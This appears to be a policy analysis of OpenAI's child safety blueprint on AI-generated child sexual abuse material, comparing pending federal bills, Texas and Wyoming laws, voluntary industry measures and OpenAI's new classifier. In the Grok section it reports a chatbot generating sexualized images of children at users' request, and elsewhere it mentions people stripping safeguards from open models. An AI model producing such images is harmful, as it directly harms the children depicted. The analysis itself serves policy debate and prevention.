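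A student whose classmate used an AI image editor on her photograph might sue the editor's developer, arguing that it recklessly made child pornography available to him. It is unclear whether section 230 protects a company from claims over pictures its own model generates, but the bill would make that question irrelevant here. The developer could still defeat a claim that it recklessly hosted the picture or made it available by removing the picture within 48 hours of learning about it. That defense suits a website that stores other people's files better than a company whose product made the picture.

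The bill would also fix a weakness in the remedies under obscenity law. An identifiable minor shown in an image that violates section 1466A could sue for the $150,000 that section 2255 guarantees. Courts would have to order restitution in such cases too.

In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) objects that the bill threatens everyone who uses encrypted messaging. Under the bill, offering encryption cannot by itself be a basis for liability in these lawsuits. But a plaintiff could use a company's encryption choices as evidence of its intent, and a company that could not remove a file without weakening encryption would have to prove this at trial. The objection is reasonable, since the cost of reaching trial alone might change what a small messaging company offers.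 The objection matters less for chatbots, which have to read a message to answer it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the STOP CSAM Act unanimously in June 2025. On July 14, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley's office announced that the Senate's version of the defense bill included the act (*Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On December 4, Mullin expected Congress to vote the following week on a final defense bill that could include it. He objects to adding the act to the defense bill because doing so sharply limits debate and changes.

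### How the bills match OpenAI's requests

Three other bills cover parts of the federal request. The Safe Cloud Storage Act would give police contractors a protection that, according to LegiList, now covers only vendors storing CSAM for NCMEC. The James T. Woods Act, named after a teenager who died by suicide after online sexual extortion, deals with sentencing for CSAM, threats to distribute it and schemes to coerce children into violence, according to Roll Call's *Senate Judiciary advances child online safety measures* (2026). It builds on a bill the House had already passed, apparently H.R. 6719. H.R. 6719 would also expand reporting requirements, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

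The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves for $150,000, or $250,000 if the case involved stalking, harassment or sexual assault. They could sue someone who made a picture but never shared it, if that person knew of or ignored the likelihood of harm. But the picture must be indistinguishable from a real one, so a student could not sue over a crude fake even if everyone at school recognized her.

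Grassley and Durbin filed the Woods, DEFIANCE and STOP CSAM acts as proposed additions to the defense bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Durbin Advance Bipartisan Packages in National Defense Authorization Act*. The ENFORCE Act is not on their list.

| Bill | Closest request in the blueprint | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act | Accountability of offenders | Passed the Senate in December 2025; waiting in the House in August 2026 |
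| Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act | Definitions, from the list for states | In a House committee in July 2026 |
| STOP CSAM Act | Reporting quality, evidence preservation, and accountability of companies | In the Senate defense bill; final vote expected in the week of December 7, 2026 |
| Safe Cloud Storage Act | Evidence preservation | Went from the Senate to the House in May 2026 |
| James T. Woods Act | Accountability of offenders | Approved in a Senate committee in February 2026; proposed for the defense bill |
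| DEFIANCE Act | Accountability of people who make or share deepfakes | Proposed for the defense bill |

OpenAI has not endorsed any of these bills in its main policy documents. Its June 3 public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) repeats the blueprint's requests on definitions, attempts and reporting without naming a CSAM bill. The agenda supports stronger remedies for victims of sexual deepfakes, which is the aim of the DEFIANCE Act, but doesn't mention that bill either. Its passage on child exploitation also omits the safe harbor and protection for testing, though OpenAI says its list of priorities is not exhaustive.

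The same agenda names three state measures on the safety of the most advanced AI models, from California, New York and Illinois, so OpenAI is willing to name specific legislation. Its silence on the ENFORCE Act is a little surprising, since the bill has broad support and would have almost no downside for the company beyond the added risk to testers. Its silence on the STOP CSAM Act is easier to understand, because endorsing that bill would mean accepting new penalties and lawsuits. Endorsing it would also show that OpenAI thinks companies like itself should be held accountable.

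### A case that crosses state lines

An example shows the gap between jurisdictions. Suppose a man in Iowa uses an online image generator to make an obscene, photorealistic picture of an invented child, then emails it to a man in Alabama. The company reports him to NCMEC, which makes the report available to police in Iowa.

The Iowa police probably have no state charge to bring, because Iowa law generally covers such a picture only if somebody gives it to a minor. Alabama's definition does cover it, so prosecutors there could pursue the recipient. They might also try to charge the sender, but they would have to bring him from Iowa, where he had probably broken no state law. Federal prosecutors could charge both men under section 1466A, which carries a five-year minimum sentence for distributing or receiving the picture. If federal prosecutors were too busy with larger cases, the man who made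 the picture might not be charged.

If the picture were instead a convincing edit of a real child, Iowa, Alabama and the federal government could probably all prosecute. The mismatch comes from state laws on synthetic images, which none of the pending federal bills would change. The ENFORCE Act would make a federal conviction more serious, but only Iowa's legislature can give an Iowa county attorney a state charge to bring. Congress could encourage states to adopt matching definitions, for example by attaching conditions to grants, but the blueprint does not suggest this.

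Companies would also still face different state rules, because the STOP CSAM Act would preserve victims' rights under state law and let states enforce laws that protect victims at least as well as the Act does. This is good for victims, but it sets a federal minimum rather than the uniform rules that "harmonization" seems to promise providers.

### The executive order and preemption

Congress could create more uniformity through preemption (overriding state law with federal law). President Trump urged it to do this for AI in Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. According to the North Dakota Legislative Council, the order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, a review of each state's AI laws, and recommendations for legislation to preempt those that conflict with it. The order makes an exception for state laws on child safety.

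The order cannot repeal a state statute, and the exception should cover a ban on AI-generated CSAM. The exception's limits are less clear for laws that also regulate ordinary AI products. Ohio's SB 163, for example, combines child pornography offenses with a watermarking requirement. A federal official could accept the offenses as child safety law but object to the watermarking requirement.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as covering laws related to AI development. A ban on possessing CSAM has little to do with developing AI. The state CSAM laws that come closest to regulating AI development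 are Wyoming's, which punishes people who develop systems designed to create child pornography, and those in Texas and Louisiana on using children's images to train such systems. Congress would need to exempt these laws clearly.

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law on digital replicas. In September, Senate negotiators had another draft that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No general preemption law appears to have passed by early December 2026.

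OpenAI's position on preemption is narrower than these proposals. Its June agenda supports overriding state laws only where a comprehensive federal framework covers the same risks from advanced models. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would keep supporting state AI safety legislation until Congress acts. This is consistent with asking states for new CSAM laws. But the agenda does not ask Congress to exempt child exploitation laws from any preemption bill, which would be a simple way to protect the state reforms OpenAI wants.

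## What the blueprint leaves voluntary or does not request

OpenAI asks legislators for new rules about offenders and new protection for companies. Apart from a vague federal request for "accountability", it asks for nothing that would bind companies. Its other recommendations for companies are best practices, which they could ignore without breaking any law OpenAI proposes.

### The advice to companies

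OpenAI advises companies to bundle related files when reporting, to identify the suspected offender by account, email address or phone number, and to include any hashes (digital fingerprints that let investigators recognize a file they have seen before). Companies should also give separate times for the activity, the detection and the report, and mark urgent cases.

The blueprint's product advice is less strict. It recommends that AI systems refuse prohibited requests, detect repeated probing, and slow down users who seem intent on exploitation or escalate their cases.

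Many of these items apply only "where available" or "where feasible". These qualifiers are sensible, since a company can't report a phone number it never collected, but they make it hard to tell whether anyone has complied. In their foreword, Jackson and Brown ask for specific commitments and "the willingness of industry to be held accountable against them". The best practices are weak by that standard because they include no targets, deadlines or requests that companies publish results. OpenAI calls periodic evaluation essential but doesn't say who should do it.

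The blueprint does not ask companies to publish the figures needed to tell whether they bundle reports, as OpenAI now recommends. From January to June 2025, OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports containing 74,559 pieces of content. That is slightly less than one file per report, so some reports must have contained no file, perhaps because they concerned text. It also means that either most incidents involved a single file or OpenAI was not yet bundling reports, but the totals don't show which.

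### Why not make it law?

OpenAI favors voluntary measures mainly because they are faster. It says better reports are among the most effective ways to improve outcomes "without waiting for new laws". Flexibility is another good reason to keep measures voluntary, because a statute that required a particular filter could be out of date within a year.

Voluntary detection also has a constitutional advantage. Courts generally treat a company's voluntary scan of its users' files as a private search, which the Fourth Amendment does not restrict. If a law required the scanning, a defendant could argue that the company was acting for the government and needed a warrant. A badly drafted duty to search could therefore lead courts to exclude evidence that prosecutors now obtain without difficulty.

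ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free safety software, warns in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that stricter regulation without better tools could leave only large incumbents able to comply. But it also says that thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing at all. Voluntary standards work on companies that already want to cooperate, which are not prosecutors' main concern.

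These arguments are strong for detection and refusal, where methods change quickly, but weak for the contents of a report, because investigators will always need to know who did something and when. Congress could require companies to include this information when they have it, as the STOP CSAM Act would, without dictating how they build filters.

### Laws that apply to developers and tools

Texas and Wyoming have created offenses that apply before anyone generates an image. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 20*, in force since September 1, 2025, makes it a crime to use an image of an actual child with the intent to train an AI model to produce child pornography. The image does not have to be sexual, so a school photograph is enough, and the model does not have to work. A first offense is a state jail felony, punishable by 180 days to two years of confinement.

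The Texas law is aimed at people who deliberately build an abuse model from pictures of children. A developer who carelessly collects abuse images from the web does not commit the offense, because they do not intend to produce child pornography. The law also does not require anyone to inspect a dataset. The National Association of Attorneys General article therefore makes the law sound broader than it is when it describes Texas as the first state to expressly regulate the "AI training-data pipeline".

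A Wyoming law in force since July 1, 2026 makes it a crime to knowingly develop or distribute an AI system "specifically designed" to create, distribute or promote child pornography or synthetic sexual material, meaning realistic depictions of a specific person's intimate parts. Prosecutors must also prove that the person intended others to use the system for child pornography or knew that it would be used that way. The maximum sentence is ten years.

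Wyoming's law exempts systems that produce such content "solely as a result of user prompts or inputs", provided the developer did not intend to encourage it. This exemption should cover any general-purpose image generator. In a February 26 letter, the technology trade association NetChoice (2026) supported the bill's goals but warned that the draft would expose legitimate developers to "unpredictable liability". The draft may have differed from the enacted offense, which poses little threat to these developers.

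The same Wyoming act also gives developers a protection from damages that OpenAI did not request. It applies when somebody else uses their system with intent to break the law or cause harm, unless the developers knew or intended that the system's primary purpose would be illegal. A student in Wyoming whose classmate turned her photograph into CSAM with an ordinary image editor would probably have no state claim against the developer, even if the developer had been reckless. OpenAI's proposed safe harbor would not cover reckless conduct.

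A second Texas law, *H.B. No. 581*, comes closer to imposing a duty on companies. It covers businesses that offer the public a tool for making sexual images of recognizable people. They must verify that users are adults and ensure that anyone whose face or body is used as a source is an adult who has consented. A company is exempt if it bans such images in terms that users must acknowledge and takes "affirmative steps" to limit them, such as filtering outputs or training data.

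That exemption makes good practice a condition for avoiding regulation, which is a promising way to give voluntary standards some force, though a weakness is that the steps do not have to succeed. The penalties are also oddly drafted. The law allows up to $10,000 a day for violating its age verification requirements, and more if minors gain access as a result, but sets no separate penalty for breaking the consent rule, so a company that checked its users' ages and ignored consent might owe nothing.

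| Law | Conduct it covers | Why a mainstream AI company would usually escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 20 | Using a real child's image to train a model to produce child pornography | It lacks the intent |
| Wyoming HB0102 | Developing or distributing a system designed for child pornography or fake intimate images | Its system has a general purpose |
| Texas HB 581 | Offering a tool for sexual images of real people without checking age and consent | It bans such images and takes steps to limit them |

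OpenAI would have lost almost nothing by endorsing all three laws, so their absence from the blueprint is hard to explain. The two Texas laws had been in force for seven months when the blueprint came out.

### Training data and victims

The blueprint contains no rule on training data, even as a best practice. In the 2024 commitments organized by Thorn, OpenAI pledged to source its datasets responsibly, remove CSAM from them and report any confirmed CSAM. The blueprint could have recommended these practices to every developer.

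In a letter to OpenAI, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024) went much further, calling for training data "thoroughly purged" of all sexually explicit material, including pornography made by adults. That would restrict lawful material, and Redmiles's experiment suggests that filtering might not remove the dangerous ability. A narrower duty to check training data against lists of known CSAM would be easier to defend and audit.

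The blueprint proposes no new remedies for victims. It mentions identifying and protecting them, but it does not propose a right to sue, compensation for costs such as therapy, or a faster way to have pictures removed.

### Grok

An episode at the social network X shows how much depends on the measures the blueprint leaves voluntary. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies harmful content online, estimates that X's built-in chatbot, Grok, produced three million sexualized images in eleven days between December 2025 and January 2026, about 23,000 of them depicting children. According to the National Association of Attorneys General article, those 23,000 images "constituted" CSAM. The Center's title uses the broader term "sexualized images", which can include a picture of a child in revealing clothes that shows no sexually explicit conduct. The number of images that could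 have supported criminal charges is unknown and probably lower than 23,000.

Better definitions would have helped in states whose laws did not cover edited images of real children, but only for pictures explicit enough to qualify. An attempt law would have added little, since Grok did what users asked. xAI, Grok's developer, would not have needed a safe harbor to discover the general problem, because it could legally have used photographs of consenting adults to test whether Grok would undress people.

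OpenAI's advice to refuse prohibited requests and slow down persistent users addresses what went wrong, but the blueprint would not have required xAI to follow it. Texas HB 581 was already in force, yet xAI could have claimed the exemption if its terms banned such images and it had taken some steps against them, even ineffective ones.

On January 23, a group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI, urging it to delete the images, suspend the users who had made them and ensure that its new safeguards did more than put the feature behind a paywall. Attorneys general can threaten lawsuits under existing law, so xAI had reason to take the letter seriously. But it arrived after the images had spread, and a legal duty to test an image editor before release might have prevented many of the images.

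### ClothOff

xAI is at least a large company with a reputation to protect. ClothOff is an app that, according to a federal complaint in New Jersey, invites users to upload pictures of clothed people and "undress" them. The plaintiff is a 16-year-old girl. She alleges that classmates used the app on Instagram photographs taken when she was 14. For a premium fee, she says, users could choose from a menu of pornographic poses. She is suing the developer, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., which allegedly runs ten similar services, and its owners.

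If her account is right, the blueprint would do little about the company. The attempt proposal is meant for systems that refuse requests, and the safe harbor is meant for companies that want to find their own weaknesses. The guidance on preventing fake nudes is voluntary, and a business that sells them has no reason to follow it. A clearer state definition could make it easier to charge the classmates, though New Jersey is not among the five states that reportedly lack a law.

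The Texas and Wyoming laws fit this case much better. Under rules like those in HB 581, the app would have had to turn away the classmates if they were under 18, and could not have used a photograph of a 14-year-old. The plaintiff also alleges that ClothOff uses her image to train its system to make better CSAM. That is close to the conduct SB 20 punishes, though prosecutors would have to prove the intent.

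Wyoming's offense might apply too, because it covers systems designed to make fake intimate images of real people when the developer knows others will use them for child pornography. ClothOff could reply that its pictures result solely from user inputs, but a menu of poses supplied by the company would weaken that defense. Prosecutors would still have to find the owners and get them into court, which is often the hardest part of a case against such a service. A lawsuit may be more realistic for the girl than a prosecution, but the blueprint would not make suing easier.

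### Models on a user's own computer

All of OpenAI's product advice assumes that a company can see the prompt. When someone downloads a model and runs it at home, no company is there to refuse, review or report the request. The National Association of Attorneys General article explains that federal reporting law depends on companies finding material on their own servers, so images made on a private device fall outside it. The article discusses language models, but the same is true of image generators. The article also cites a Reuters report that security researchers found hundreds of cases of people explicitly removing an open model's safeguards.

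OpenAI's proposed definitions would still apply to these users, subject to the constitutional protection for possessing obscene synthetic images at home, but the users would be hard to find. Even Anderegg came to police attention only because he allegedly sent images to someone on Instagram.

Nobody can fix the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Legislators have more influence before release, when the developer can still clean the training data and test the model, and over websites that distribute versions adapted for abuse. Wyoming's offense covers people who make or share such versions, but not the developer of the original model. The blueprint proposes nothing for either the pre-release stage or the distribution of adapted versions. That is a serious omission in a document about generative AI, though rules for local models would mostly affect companies and hobbyists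 other than OpenAI.

### The tools OpenAI released in November 2026

On November 16, OpenAI introduced several voluntary measures that it says build on the blueprint, according to *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The most important is a free image classifier, software that estimates whether a picture is CSAM. A classifier can sometimes recognize newly generated pictures, which hash matching can't do because it only finds copies of known files.

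Newsroom America reports that this is the first widely available classifier with a specific signal for material that may be AI-generated. Smaller companies can use that signal to follow the blueprint's advice on labeling. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier.

OpenAI estimated that, on user-uploaded images, the classifier would flag 48% fewer pictures than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Results varied among early partners. At fal, a platform for AI media models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, a video company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

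The share of a classifier's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common abuse is on the platform. A classifier might catch 90% of abuse images and wrongly flag one innocent picture in 1,000. If one upload in 100 is abusive, 100,000 uploads produce 900 correct flags and 99 mistakes. If one in 10,000 is abusive, they produce nine correct flags and about 100 mistakes. This is a strong argument for the human review OpenAI recommends, and against any law requiring companies to report every flag automatically.

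OpenAI also published a model card, a document that explains how a system was built and how well it performs. The card includes sections on demographic performance and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026). ROOST calls it the first for any CSAM classifier, and notes that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) praises the disclosure and highlights its most troubling result. The main signal detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They add that nobody can tell whether competing tools do better,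 because their makers publish nothing comparable. Co-author Camille François works at ROOST, which helped launch the classifier, so the criticism is informed but not fully independent.

The disclosure is the kind of specific, checkable commitment that Jackson and Brown described, and no law required it. It is less clear that others will make similar disclosures. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that competition made model cards normal in the rest of AI, because developers choosing among hundreds of models wanted reliable information. The market for CSAM detection is so concentrated that sellers never faced that pressure. A legislature could create it by requiring published error rates for detection tools, without dictating how anyone builds them.

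ChatGPT also began showing warnings to people who try to find abusive material. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, while keeping specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI consulted the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and two academics who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages.

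This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's earlier policy of reporting uploads and requests to NCMEC and immediately banning the accounts. The two policies may cover different conduct, since looking for material differs from uploading it or asking ChatGPT to make it. If they overlap, OpenAI is giving some first-time offenders a day's pause for conduct that it wants states to treat as a crime. A warning may well prevent more abuse than an arrest, but OpenAI should explain which conduct leads to a warning rather than a report and a ban, particularly if states write attempt laws at its request.

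### Reactions to the blueprint

Most of the blueprint's named supporters wrote its forewords, and their organizations also gave OpenAI feedback on it. No prominent critic appears to have published a detailed objection. This probably reflects a lack of attention to the legal proposals more than agreement with them, since defense lawyers and the technology industry have opposed similar state bills.

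Press coverage mostly summarized the three priorities. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* (2026) was a little more skeptical, noting open questions about enforcement, accountability and whether other major AI companies would follow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses child sexual abuse. The guidance is useful but doesn't commit Anthropic or Google to the blueprint's standards for reporting or refusals.
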